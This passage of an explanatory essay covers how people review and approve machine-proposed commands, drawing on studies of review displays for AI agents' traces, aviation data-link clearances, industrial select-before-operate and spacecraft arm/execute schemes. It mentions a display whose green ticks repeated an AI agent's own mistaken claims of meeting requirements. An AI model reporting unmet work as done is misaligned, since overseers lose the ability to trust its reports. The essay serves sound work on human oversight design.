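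For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement or an assumption brought up the step and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this display and half with the ordinary trace. Those who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from no change.

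The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" because a tick could not show doubt. Hossain and colleagues found the opposite effect on confidence. People who used their consequence screen had a slightly more accurate sense of when they were right than those who used the log. The source of the summaries may explain the difference. Hossain's statements were all true and came from a record that the agent could not alter, while the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form.

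### Text, maps and speech in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have compared ways of presenting commands for much longer, using clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers send to pilots. A clearance usually comes from a person, not a machine, but the pilot's task resembles a reviewer's. The pilot has to decide whether to accept a command that will change what the aircraft does, and controllers sometimes make mistakes.

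Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, gave nine airline pilots clearances in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pilots either heard each clearance, read it as text, or saw it drawn on the cockpit's map and instruments. Some clearances would have taken the aircraft into a thunderstorm, and others contained routing errors, such as a runway that did not exist at the destination.

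The pilots caught 91% of the faulty clearances in graphic form, 78% as text and 76% by voice, though with so few pilots these overall differences could be chance. The difference was clearest for clearances that sent the aircraft through a thunderstorm. Pilots who saw the new route drawn on the map recognised all of these errors immediately. With text or voice, they recognised only about half immediately and found most of the others later, while reading the clearance back or entering it into the flight computer. The map already displayed the weather radar, so pilots could see when a route crossed a storm. Pilots who had only words had to work out where the route went before they could compare it with the weather.

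The map helped less with errors that had no visible hazard beside them. Across all formats, the pilots caught 96% of the weather errors but only 55% of the routing errors. When a route looks odd, the controller often has reasons the crew cannot see, and pilots are used to accepting such routes. Some pilots also said the graphic version made details such as altitude limits and runway changes harder to notice, because it spread them over several instruments. Eight of the nine pilots wanted text and graphics together.

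In a later FAA-sponsored project, reported in *DataComm*, Gallimore, Shingledecker and Tsang (2013) tested the combination of text and a map. Pilots studied a flight plan and then accepted or rejected a series of clearances, half of them wrong. The clearances varied in the number of elements, such as a heading, an altitude or a point on the route. For clearances with one or two elements, adding a map made no significant difference to time or accuracy. For clearances with five, pilots took 17.5 seconds on average with text alone and 10.3 seconds with text and a map. Accuracy improved significantly only at three elements, from 78% to 90%, and at six, from 70% to 86%.

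The researchers then added a side view of the aircraft's altitude along the route. At five elements, the average time went back up to 17.7 seconds, which cancelled the whole saving from the map. Pilots said the map already showed the altitude and they did not need it twice. More information helped in Hossain's experiment because the plain prompt lacked facts that people needed, but here the extra display only gave the pilots more to look at.

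Complicated requests also made pilots refuse correct clearances. When requests had nine elements, pilots rejected 94% of the bad clearances but accepted only 46% of the good ones, which Gallimore and colleagues attribute to discomfort with the information. The 94% catch rate alone therefore overstates how well the pilots distinguished good clearances from bad ones.

Another problem is that reading a message takes a pilot's eyes off the instruments and the window. In *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm*, another FAA-funded study, Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues (2015) tested a synthetic voice that read each message aloud as it appeared on the screen. Sixteen two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator with and without the voice. With the voice, pilots looked down more often but more briefly, and spent less time looking down in total. The voice did not make them slower to open or acknowledge messages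 when other radio traffic was in progress.

Earlier experiments that Lennertz and colleagues review had mixed results. Helleberg and Wickens found in 2003 that pilots flew more precisely and spotted other aircraft sooner with text alone than with text and speech. Lancaster and Casali found in 2008 that text alone produced the highest workload and the most time looking down. These studies mainly measured where pilots looked, how quickly they responded and how well they flew. They are evidence that speech can let a reviewer look elsewhere, but not that it helps the reviewer recognise a wrong command.

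### Showing the situation or the answer

A machine can display what it has detected and leave the response to the person, or it can display what the person should do. Aviation researchers call the first a status display and the second a command display. If ice has formed on an aircraft's tail, for example, a status display might show the ice, while a command display might show an instruction to retract the flaps.

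Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status displays with command displays in a study of 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. The displays represented a "smart icing system", which, according to Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), detects ice from its effect on the aircraft's performance and handling. The experimenters sometimes made the system give wrong information.

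When the information was accurate, both displays helped pilots deal with the ice. When it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without one. The harm was greatest with command displays and when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the machine is perfectly reliable. The sample was small, with nine pilots per group. Wrong information also hurt performance with both types of display, so a status display gives only partial protection.

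The difference probably arises because a command leaves out the step at which a pilot could notice the mistake. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft feels and then choose a response. An instruction to retract the flaps gives the pilot much less to compare. Every request for approval has this drawback because it proposes an action. Designers can reduce the problem by putting the facts that led to the proposal beside it, without a verdict. Hossain's consequence screen did this by showing where the attachment had come from and leaving the reviewer to decide whether that was allowed.

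### When reasons and confidence figures help

A reason attached to a request can make the reviewer more willing to believe that the command is right, and it can also make the command easier to check. Only easier checking reliably helps to catch errors. Hossain and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, warn that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a machine unless the explanations make verification easier.

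Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a command is wrong, a wrong command would cost $5,000, and a check that would reveal the error takes $60 worth of time. The expected loss from not checking is $100 (0.02 × $5,000), so the check is worth making. If the agent adds a fluent explanation that lowers the developer's estimate to 1%, the expected loss by that estimate is $50, less than the cost of the check. The developer then approves without looking, even though the command is as likely to be wrong as before. If the agent instead supplies a link that cuts the cost of the check to $5, checking is worthwhile even at an estimated risk of 1%.

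If the agent from the first section justifies deleting the "old_exports" folder with "This folder is no longer needed", the developer may be persuaded but has nothing to check. If it gives the reason "No program has opened this folder since last November" and links to the access records, the developer can verify that in a few seconds. Deleting the folder could still be a mistake, because the company's auditors may want the files in March. Even a true and checkable reason can draw the developer's attention to the facts the agent considered and away from those it never had.

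Confidence figures have had less testing. Neither Hossain nor Grunde-McLaughlin showed reviewers a figure for the machine's confidence, and both measured only how confident the reviewers felt. In principle, a figure is useful if it helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose 100 requests contain eight errors and a reviewer has time to check 20 of them thoroughly. If the machine reports 92% confidence for every request, the figure is accurate on average but doesn't help the reviewer choose which requests to check, and 20 random checks will find 1.6 errors on average. If it reports 80% for 20 of the requests and 95% for the others, and both figures are accurate, checking the 20 less certain requests will find four of the eight errors.

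A confidence figure has to be correct on average and separate risky requests from safe ones. It also has to refer to the right question. A coding agent may have good grounds for 99% confidence that a deletion will run without an error message, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the user wants the files deleted.

### Building a better request

These findings suggest that the approval request for deleting "old_exports" should start with the user's instruction to free up space and any limits the user set. The exact command would appear below that, and the software should check it again if anything changes after the review. The request would then show the command's effect, such as how many files it would delete and how many of them have no backup, using information from the file system and not from the agent. A developer who doubted the numbers could open the list of files.

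The request should also list what the agent assumed and what it could not find out. In this case, the reviewer might read that the agent assumed nobody needs the files because no program had opened them, and that it found no record of who created them. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies praised the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. Both her team and Hossain's gave missing evidence its own label so that it would not look like a pass or a failure. This seems sensible, although neither team measured the benefit separately.

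A graphic is worth adding when it can show both the proposed action and the danger, such as a route crossing a storm. A map of folders could quickly show that a deletion includes files outside the project. It would help little with a one-line change to a settings file, where the developer needs to see the old and new text.

A request this detailed takes time to read, so it is most useful after an automatic check has removed the routine commands. In Hossain's experiment, the consequence screen raised the catch rate by about 31 percentage points over the plain prompt, but it also added about 17 seconds per decision and raised the false refusal rate by about 6 points. If those differences held for 10,000 unscreened commands, ten of them wrong, reviewers using the consequence screen would catch about three more errors, but they would spend 47 more hours and make some 580 more false refusals.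 If an automatic check first picked out 100 commands, eight of them wrong, they would catch two or three more errors, spend 28 more minutes and make about five more false refusals. Both gains could be smaller in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were wrong, and people who rarely see a bad request may stop reading closely.

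## When the machine does something other than what was approved

A reviewer can read a command correctly, judge it sensibly and still get an unwanted result, because the machine may interpret the command differently or add to it. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg, France, tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. Olson recounts that the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

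### Goal conflicts and implementation conflicts

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes this kind of problem from a goal conflict, in which the fault is in the command itself. A goal conflict is a mismatch between the command and what the situation permits or requires. The command may break a regulation or some other limit on the flight, or it may be impossible, like a clearance to "descend" to 15,000 feet when the aircraft is at 12,000.

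An implementation conflict is a mismatch between what the reviewer expects an approved command to do and what the machine does. The machine may do less than expected, do more, or do the job in an unwanted way. For example, in the move to a parallel runway described in the first section, the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions.

A pilot can detect the impossible descent just by comparing the clearance with the altimeter. But an instruction to use the parallel runway doesn't mention that the altitude restrictions will disappear, so the pilot has to know how the computer handles runway changes or look at the result.

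Deleting "old_exports" could go wrong in both ways. The auditors need the files, which is a goal conflict, and another program could add new files before the command runs, which would be an implementation conflict.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In an experiment published in 2001, Olson and Sarter tested how well pilots detect such conflicts. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances sent by data link, which carries commands and replies as digital messages instead of speech. Each descent contained a different conflict, caused either by the clearance or by how the automation carried it out. The researchers also varied the time pressure, whether the display used text or graphics, and whether the clearance went into the aircraft's computers automatically.

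The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, so they did not stop actions they had reason to refuse or interrupt. They did worse under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. The study used only eight conflicts, so the choice of cases could explain some of the difference in detection between the two kinds. The poor detection overall is harder to attribute to the study's design, because every descent contained a conflict, whereas conflicts are rare on airline flights and pilots have less reason to look for them.

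Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Olson's later review adds that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the indications that would confirm what they expect instead of scanning all their instruments.

That habit explains why extra actions are hard to notice. Suppose a pilot expects a command to change A and B, and then checks both. If the machine changes only A, the check of B fails and the pilot notices. If the machine changes A, B and C, both checks succeed, and the pilot has no reason to look at C. For example, after a runway change, the pilot sees the correct new runway on the display and moves on, unaware that the machine has also removed the altitude restrictions.

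Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight computer page with the information needed to detect one error still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The computer also shows only a small part of its data at once, so pilots have to realise that a piece of information matters and remember which page it is on.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft type were the least likely to detect the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet flown enough to replace it with knowledge of their own.

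*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind this work, also links poor detection to trust. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control did worse, which makes sense, since someone who assumes a clearance is correct has little reason to compare it with the situation. Detection was also poor among pilots with low trust in the automation, which is more surprising, because one might expect suspicious pilots to check more. Perhaps they use the automation less and so know less about what it will do, or perhaps pilots who often fail to predict the automation come to distrust it. Either way, telling reviewers to be more suspicious of the machine may not improve their detection.

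### What auto-loading removes

Auto-loading transfers a received command into the control system without retyping, so that it is ready to run once the reviewer accepts it. A pilot who receives a new route by voice can make a mistake when hearing it, writing it down or typing it into the flight computer. ALPA's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC* (2024), guidance from the American airline pilots' union on controller-pilot data link communications, says auto-loading eliminates typing errors. The benefit is greatest for routes that contain coordinates. The *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) from L3Harris, the contractor for the US data-link programme, advises pilots not to build such routes by hand and gives the example of a route around closed airspace that passes through N39°20.64' W121°30.11'.

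Olson found that pilots whose clearances loaded automatically were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their own. They also knew less about the aircraft's current state, which slowed or misdirected their response when the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb. Some tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot, which was following the clearance correctly.

Hahn and Hansman, whose comparison of voice, text and graphics appears in the previous section, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their pilots programmed some clearances by hand and had others programmed automatically, and the results suggested that automatic programming might be better for detecting errors. Hahn and Hansman think it relieved pilots of some mental work and let them concentrate on where the route would take them. Chandra's earlier experiment at the same laboratory had suggested the opposite,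 but it had only six pilots and used a different procedure for each display format, so it could not isolate the effect of automation.

Olson's review suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Automation can free pilots to think about the whole route but leave them less aware of details such as their current altitude. This fits the errors in the two studies. Hahn and Hansman used routes that led into storms or made no sense, whereas pilots could spot the false "descent" only if they knew the aircraft's altitude. A designer who adds auto-loading might therefore display the current altitude, and other facts a pilot would have noticed while typing, next to the new command.

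### Partial loads in service

Another difficulty with auto-loading in service is that the computer may load only part of the message. Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, point out that the pilot must then work out what has loaded and what to enter by hand. They cite a survey of Boeing 747-400 pilots on South Pacific routes, 90 of whom had received messages that could load automatically. Of these, 36% found it moderately difficult or difficult to predict which part would load, 24% had similar difficulty knowing where to review the changes, and 22% had overlooked the "LOAD" prompt at least once. The survey dates from 2001, but pilots still have the same problem.

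L3Harris' *CPDLC DCL SID Loading Example* (2023) describes a flight from Dallas to Helsinki. The original plan began with a departure procedure called DALL2, a published path for leaving the airport. The revised clearance replaced it with another, ZACHH4. The message on the screen names ZACHH4, but pressing "LOAD" loads only part of the message and leaves the new procedure out. A pilot who has read and agreed with the whole message still has to select ZACHH4 by hand.

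In August 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported in a safety alert, *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, that 20 aircraft leaving Teterboro Airport, near New York, in 2022 had flown directly into the path of aircraft arriving at nearby Newark. Controllers had to arrange turns quickly to keep them clear of other traffic. The FAA concluded that the probable cause was the crews' failure to re-enter the departure procedure after receiving a partial reroute, a message that replaces only part of the planned route.

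The messages to these crews included several reminders, such as an instruction to load the new route, the name of the departure procedure and the full route as text. Another FAA safety notice describes a feature that makes this error easier to commit. When a pilot loads and activates a route change, expecting to alter only the later part of the route, some flight computers also erase the departure procedure at the beginning. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed this kind of extra action most often.

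Repairing a partial load by hand can introduce another mistake. In a crew report published by In Flight USA, a revised departure did not load properly, so one of the pilots entered it manually. The pilot forgot to select the section connecting it to the rest of the route, which left an incorrect direct leg between two waypoints. Both pilots missed the error when they verified the route.

### When one name means two places

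A flight computer can load a complete message and still select the wrong waypoint, because some of these named positions along a route share a name. L3Harris warns that some flight computers make this error, and gives the example of an instruction to fly directly to a waypoint called IOW and then continue on the existing route. IOW was already on the route, but the computer selected another IOW because it was closer to the aircraft.

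The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, discussed the same fault in May 2026. ICAO's *CPDLC Uplink Issue Caused by Duplicate 5LNC* (2026) reports cases in which aircraft unexpectedly left their cleared routes after such messages. Duplicate names caused problems even when the places were more than 1,000 nautical miles apart. At Cali, the crew had entered the wrong identifier, but here the controller and the pilot can both use the right name and mean the same place, while the computer looks up the name separately and finds a different place.

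The discrepancy can also arise before the message reaches the cockpit. In the FAA memorandum *Tower Data Link Services Software Error*, Szczygielski (2023) warned control towers that an aircraft could receive an incorrect clearance if a controller used a particular key to edit part of a departure. A pilot could not catch this error by comparing the loaded route with the message, because both would contain it.

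### How a crew can confirm the wrong route

The North Atlantic provides the clearest recent example of an approval that did not change what the machine would do. In December 2024 the control centre at Gander, in Canada, began to send route changes by data link to aircraft about to cross the ocean. It soon saw a significant increase in changes that crews loaded late or incorrectly. The FAA's *North Atlantic (NAT): Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, a notice from January 2026, describes the problem. Shieff (2026), in *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks*, sets out the usual sequence:

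1. The controller sends a new route.
2. The crew replies "WILCO", meaning "will comply", but does not load the route. The old route is still active in the flight computer.
3. About five minutes later, the controller sends a message asking the crew to confirm the assigned route.
4. The crew answers before loading the new route. The flight computer fills in the reply with the active route, which is still the old one.
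5. Gander's system compares the reply with the route it expects and raises an alert, which a controller has to investigate.

The crew has now given two contradictory replies about the route. They accepted the new route with "WILCO", although the aircraft will not fly it unless they load it, and then confirmed the old route in their later reply. If they load the new route a minute afterwards, the aircraft will fly correctly, but not on the route they confirmed. Richard Boll describes the same flight computer behaviour in NBAA (2026), an article from the US business aviation association.

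The wording of the messages made mistakes more likely. "CLEARED TO", followed by a waypoint and "VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE", means that the crew should follow a new route to that waypoint, but it looks like permission to fly straight there. "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE" also introduces a new route, but it looks like approval of the original plan. According to IATA's *Gander CPDLC Route Clearance Uplinks* (2026), a briefing from the airlines' trade association, some aircraft may not display the new route until the crew selects "LOAD". A crew that replies before loading the route may therefore accept it without having seen it.

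Even a correctly loaded route could have a gap. In an IATA example, a flight's plan ended at a waypoint called EVRIN. If the controller cleared the flight along a new route to ELSOX, which was not on the original plan, the computer had no instruction for getting from ELSOX to the rest of the route. If the controller's message continued from ELSOX to EVRIN, the new and old routes joined. The crew might also have to re-enter wind data and altitude or speed limits after loading either version.

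Shieff reports 475 lateral errors in the North Atlantic in 2025, 71% more than in 2024. These figures don't isolate the effect of auto-loading, because they include errors with other causes and Gander went back to giving these route changes by voice in May 2025. Crews made the same basic error before the new procedure. Cardosi and Lennertz describe 133 reported deviations and prevented deviations in the North Atlantic in 2020. In 24 of them, the crew flew or intended to fly the original plan instead of the route in the clearance.

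In June 2026 the Canadian air navigation company NAV CANADA was still using voice for route changes because of pilot confusion and controller workload, according to its *AIP Canada Supplement 052/2026* (2026). It resumed data-link route changes on 3 July. According to *AIP Canada Supplement 065/2026* (2026), the new messages automatically reconnect to the original plan at a named waypoint, which removes the gap. Controllers still use voice when that is impossible. Crews must now read the message, load the route, review it and activate it before replying "WILCO". If they follow this order, the reply is evidence that the aircraft has the route.

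### Tying the approval to the action

Training can teach pilots which parts of a message do not load, but those parts may change with each new software version. Software designers can address implementation conflicts more directly by making the machine commit to an interpretation before the reviewer decides. Four principles follow from the failures above.

Before a person accepts a command, the machine should work out what it will do and display that next to the original command. For a route change, the computer would draw the route it has loaded, mark any gap, and list everything it had removed, such as a departure procedure or three altitude restrictions. The display should include every change, not just the requested ones, because pilots don't look for deletions they don't expect.

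Olson recommends feedback about what the automation will do next and why, with colour or sound to draw attention to important changes. Olson also describes an "agenda manager", which is designed to infer the pilots' goals from what they say and do, then compare them with the automation's goals. It had been only partly successful by 2001. Listing the changes is easier because the software doesn't have to infer the pilots' goals.

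**An approval should apply only to the exact command and its arguments.** The arguments are the details that a command acts on, such as the folder in a deletion or the waypoint in a route change. Before asking for approval, the software should replace anything ambiguous with a specific value, such as a waypoint's name with its coordinates or a short folder name with the full path. It should then store the approved version and run only that. If the agent later proposes the same deletion in another folder, the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Standing permissions reduce the number of requests but remove this protection.

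Even when the software runs exactly the command that was approved, the effect can differ from the preview if the situation has changed. The preview shows the effect of running the command in a particular situation, so the approval should apply to both. In the "old_exports" example, the command contains the folder's full path, and the relevant facts about the situation include the list of files inside and when each last changed. The software can store a short digital fingerprint of that list along with the approval.

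**The software should ask again if anything relevant changes.** Immediately before deleting the folder, it makes a new fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. If a program has added two files while the request was pending, the fingerprints differ, so the software stops and shows the developer the new files. It should also prevent changes between the comparison and the deletion, or the result could again differ from the preview.

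Deciding what counts as relevant is difficult. An aircraft's position changes every second, so a request that expired whenever it moved would be useless, but a change in position that makes the new route impossible does matter. If the definition of S is too narrow, the software will miss important changes. If it is too broad, the software will send people repeated requests about trivial changes, which will use up their attention, as described earlier. A designer could allow small changes, such as a few seconds' difference in arrival time, within a range that the reviewer has seen and accepted.

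**Comparing the result with what the reviewer approved can reveal a mismatch.** Some air traffic control systems do this with altitude. IFALPA's *Downlink of pilot selected levels* (2019), a position paper from the international federation of pilots' associations, describes a transponder that sends the altitude selected in the cockpit to the ground. If it differs from the altitude in the controller's system, the controller gets an alert. Route comparisons work too. Of the 24 North Atlantic cases in 2020 in which crews followed or meant to follow the original plan, route checks exposed 19 before the aircraft went off course.

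This kind of comparison prevents harm only if the error can still be corrected. It worked in those 19 cases because the aircraft had not yet reached the point where the routes separated. After a deletion, it would only show the developer which files were gone. The software therefore has to compare the planned effect of an irreversible command with the approved effect before running it. It should look for additions as well as omissions, because checking only that "old_exports" is deleted would not reveal that the command also deletes another folder.

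None of this detects a goal conflict. If a controller clears an aircraft flying at 12,000 feet to "descend" to 15,000 and the pilot accepts, the cockpit setting and the controller's record will both show 15,000, and no alert will follow. Catching that error requires comparing the clearance with the aircraft's current altitude, and the flight computer has both numbers.

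## How commands and approvals travel between machine and reviewer

When the reviewer and the machine are in different places, a fault in the link between them can lead to the wrong action even if the reviewer judges well. Suppose a control program at an unstaffed electrical substation proposes to open circuit breaker 14, which would disconnect an overheating power line, and an operator in a control room 50 km away has to approve. The link must deliver the request intact, because if "14" becomes "15", the operator will be judging the wrong line. It must also show current conditions, because the operator would refuse if another line had just failed and left this one as a hospital's only supply. When several requests are waiting, the link must match each answer to the right request. It must also give the substation a way to verify that the approval came from the operator.

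### Damaged, lost and reordered messages

Electrical noise can change part of a message. DNP3, a communication standard that many electricity and water companies use, guards against this with checksums, numbers that the sender calculates from each short block of data. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the data if the numbers differ, which is usually safer than acting on a damaged message.

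A checksum doesn't prove who sent a message, because an attacker can calculate a correct one for a forged command. To let the receiver verify the sender, the two ends can share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver uses it to check the code. DNP3 offers this as an option. The code should cover the command, all its details and a number that never repeats. Without that number, an attacker could record a genuine approval to open breaker 14 and send it again next week.

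When a machine asks an operator to approve opening a circuit breaker, the effect of a lost message depends on which message is lost. If the request is lost, nobody answers and the breaker stays closed. If the approval is lost, the breaker also stays closed, but the operator thinks it is open. A lost confirmation may be the worst case, because the breaker has opened but the operator sees no sign of it and approves again. A second approval has no effect on an open breaker, but it could make a drug pump give a second dose. Each command therefore needs its own number, and the machine needs to record the numbers of the commands it has already carried out. A DNP3 device that receives an exact repeat of its last request resends its earlier reply without repeating the action.

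Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If the operator approves opening the breaker, notices a mistake and sends a cancellation, the cancellation may arrive first. The substation then has nothing to cancel, and the breaker opens when the approval arrives. To prevent this, the substation can record the cancellation under the command's number and reject any later approval of that command.

### Links that carry too little

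A slow link limits what the reviewer can see. At 2,400 bits per second, the speed of some older satellite services, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 56 minutes to arrive. A rough 20-kilobyte version takes just over a minute, and 200 characters of text take less than a second. The designer has to decide how much detail to give up so that the reviewer sees more current information. The fuller requests recommended earlier, with their lists of affected files and links to evidence, are practical only if the link can carry them.

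Some links also restrict what the reviewer can send back. *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2017) describes the first data-link services planned for aircraft cruising over the United States. If a pilot added free text to a message, the ground system would reject the whole message and the controller would never see it. The same pilots could use free text over the oceans, so a pilot who kept doing so over the United States might think the controller had received a message that the system had rejected.

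### Readback and acknowledgement

In spoken air traffic control, the pilot repeats the clearance and the controller listens for differences. This readback checks both that the message arrived and that the pilot heard it correctly. A pilot who mishears "two five zero" as "two three zero" will say "two three zero" back, and the controller has a chance to correct the error.

A data-link reply is much shorter. The pilot presses a button to send "WILCO", and the system matches the reply to the clearance by a reference number. The computers have already checked the message for damage, so the pilot has less need to repeat its contents. But the controller learns only that the pilot accepted that message, not what the pilot understood it to mean. As the North Atlantic route errors showed, a crew can send "WILCO" without having loaded the new route.

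On a shared radio frequency, a pilot can make the serious error of accepting a clearance meant for another aircraft. Cardosi and Lennertz point out that data link rules this out by addressing each message to a single aircraft. The pilot can also reread a written message, unlike a spoken one. But opening and reading a message takes longer than recognising one's call sign and listening.

Controllers seem to take this into account. *Flight Crew Cooperation during live Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication trials*, by Goteman and Dekker, describes ten airline flights, each with an observer in the cockpit, through airspace controlled from Maastricht, in the Netherlands. During the later flights, controllers could send altitudes and headings by data link, but they never sent a heading that way. In several cases they gave a heading by radio to an aircraft that had received its other clearances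 by data link. Goteman and Dekker think headings carry a sense of urgency that makes data link unsuitable for them.

The change also affected how the two pilots checked each other. With radio, both could hear the clearance. One read it back to the controller, the other repeated the important parts and set the new altitude, and the first confirmed the setting. On a descent into Amsterdam, one pilot was unsure of the altitude even after a correct readback and had the other ask the controller again. A data-link message reached only the pilot who opened it. On eight of the ten flights, that pilot read the message aloud before answering, although nobody had told the crews to. Sometimes that pilot also waited until the other had set the new altitude before sending "WILCO".

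Cardosi and Lennertz warn that if the first pilot misreads a message aloud, the second may "read" what they have just heard and miss the discrepancy. They recommend that both pilots read the clearance silently and then confer before the aircraft manoeuvres, though they accept that a busy crew may not manage this for every message. Their argument is plausible, and it applies to any approval that needs two people. Goteman and Dekker recorded what crews did but not how many errors they caught, so their observations can't show which method is better.

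### Select, echo, operate, time out

Industrial control systems can build a readback into the machines. The usual method is called select-before-operate, and in DNP3 it works like this:

1. The control centre sends a "select" message with the full details of the operation, such as opening breaker 14.
2. The device at the substation checks that it can perform the operation, but leaves the breaker alone. It starts a timer and sends the details back with a status code.
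3. The control centre compares this echo with what it sent. If the two differ, or no echo arrives, it goes no further.
4. If they match, it sends an "operate" message with the same details and the next number in the sequence.
5. The device opens the breaker only if the details match the selection, the number is the next one and the timer is still running. Otherwise it rejects the command and returns a code for the reason, such as an expired timer.

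A single stray or damaged message can't open the breaker, because it would have no matching selection. An "operate" message delayed in the network until after the timer has run out is also harmless.

How much this helps the human decision depends on whether the operator confirms the selection separately. In some control rooms, the operator selects the breaker, sees it highlighted on a diagram and then confirms, which gives a second look at the choice. In others, the operator clicks once, and the software automatically sends the selection, compares the echo and sends the "operate" message in a fraction of a second. This protects against communication errors but not operator mistakes, because if the operator chose breaker 15 by mistake, the echo will correctly come back as 15.

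IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in substations, offers both direct control and select-before-operate, each with "normal" or "enhanced" security. Security here means assurance that the command worked and has little to do with keeping out attackers. Selecting a breaker reserves it for a limited time, so that a second operator can't send it a conflicting command. In the enhanced version, the selection already includes the intended action, so the device can test it in advance. The command also includes its origin and, optionally, a request for an interlock check, which tests the command against rules that block dangerous combinations of switch positions. Afterwards, the device monitors the equipment and reports whether the breaker reached the requested position.

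That final report deals with a common misunderstanding. A reviewer who sees only a green tick may not know whether it means "command received", "command accepted" or "breaker open".

### Arm and execute in spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers often split a dangerous action into two commands. For example, to fire a small explosive charge that releases a folded antenna, the control team first sends "arm", which connects the firing circuit to its power supply. The spacecraft reports that the circuit is armed, and the team sends "execute" only after checking that everything is still as it should be.

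Unlike a DNP3 selection, which exists only in the device's memory, the arm command may close a physical switch. While that switch is open, no current can reach the charge, so faulty software that issues "execute" can't fire it. If the team arms the circuit and then postpones the release, a single mistaken command is enough to fire the charge, so the circuit should disarm itself after a set time or the team should send a command to disarm it.

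Under NASA's software engineering requirements for all its safety-critical programs, no single software event or action may set off an identified hazard. The software must also reject commands that arrive out of sequence if running them in that order could be dangerous, and must check the necessary conditions before carrying out a safety-critical command.

Separate "arm" and "execute" commands do not guarantee two human decisions. If someone puts both into one file and a manager approves the file, the spacecraft receives two commands on the basis of one person's single decision. The pause between the commands helps a reviewer only if somebody looks at new information during it.

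### An approval that arrives too late

Delay in a communication link can cause an accident even when every message arrives intact. For example, a driverless vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) might request a remote reviewer's approval for a manoeuvre. If a signal takes one second each way and the reviewer needs six seconds to decide, the vehicle travels 160 metres at that speed before it receives the decision.

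| Event | Time since the picture | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle takes a picture and sends it | 0 seconds | 0 m |
| The picture reaches the reviewer | 1 second | 20 m |
| The reviewer approves | 7 seconds | 140 m |
| The approval reaches the vehicle | 8 seconds | 160 m |

The distance is the speed multiplied by the total delay, or 20 × (2 + 6) = 160 m. When the approval arrives, the vehicle is 160 m past the place for which the reviewer approved the manoeuvre. Most of this gap comes from the reviewer's thinking time, so a link with no delay would still leave a gap of 120 m.

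Suppose a vehicle sends a reviewer a picture of the road, and the picture is a reliable guide only while the vehicle is within 100 m of where it was taken. At 20 m/s, an approval based on the picture is valid for only five seconds after the picture is taken. The link adds two seconds and the reviewer needs six, so the approval arrives after eight seconds and the vehicle should reject it. For the approval to arrive in time, the vehicle could slow to 12.5 m/s, at which it covers 100 m in eight seconds, or request approval earlier for a stretch of road further ahead.

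This is why an approval needs an expiry time, which should be counted from when the machine takes the picture. If the count started when the reviewer pressed the button, the approval in the example would appear one second old on arrival, although the information behind it was eight seconds old. The two ends don't need synchronised clocks, because the vehicle can timestamp the picture with its own clock, get that timestamp back with the approval, and subtract it from the current time.

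Some aircraft already apply an age limit to data-link messages. The crew enters a maximum delay that air traffic control has specified, and the equipment rejects or flags any message that took longer to arrive. The limit covers only transmission to the cockpit, not the time the pilots then spend deciding.

An expiry time doesn't protect against sudden changes. If a child steps into the road one second after the picture is taken, an approval that arrives two seconds later is still well within its time limit, but acting on it would be dangerous. The vehicle has to check again that the road is clear immediately before it acts, as the deletion software described earlier does with the folder.

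The expiry time is necessary even with a good recheck, because the machine can recheck only what it can detect, and people are often there to judge what it can't. If the reviewer approved the manoeuvre because a police officer in the picture was waving traffic through, the vehicle may be unable to tell whether the officer still is. The expiry time limits how long the vehicle can rely on the reviewer's judgement.

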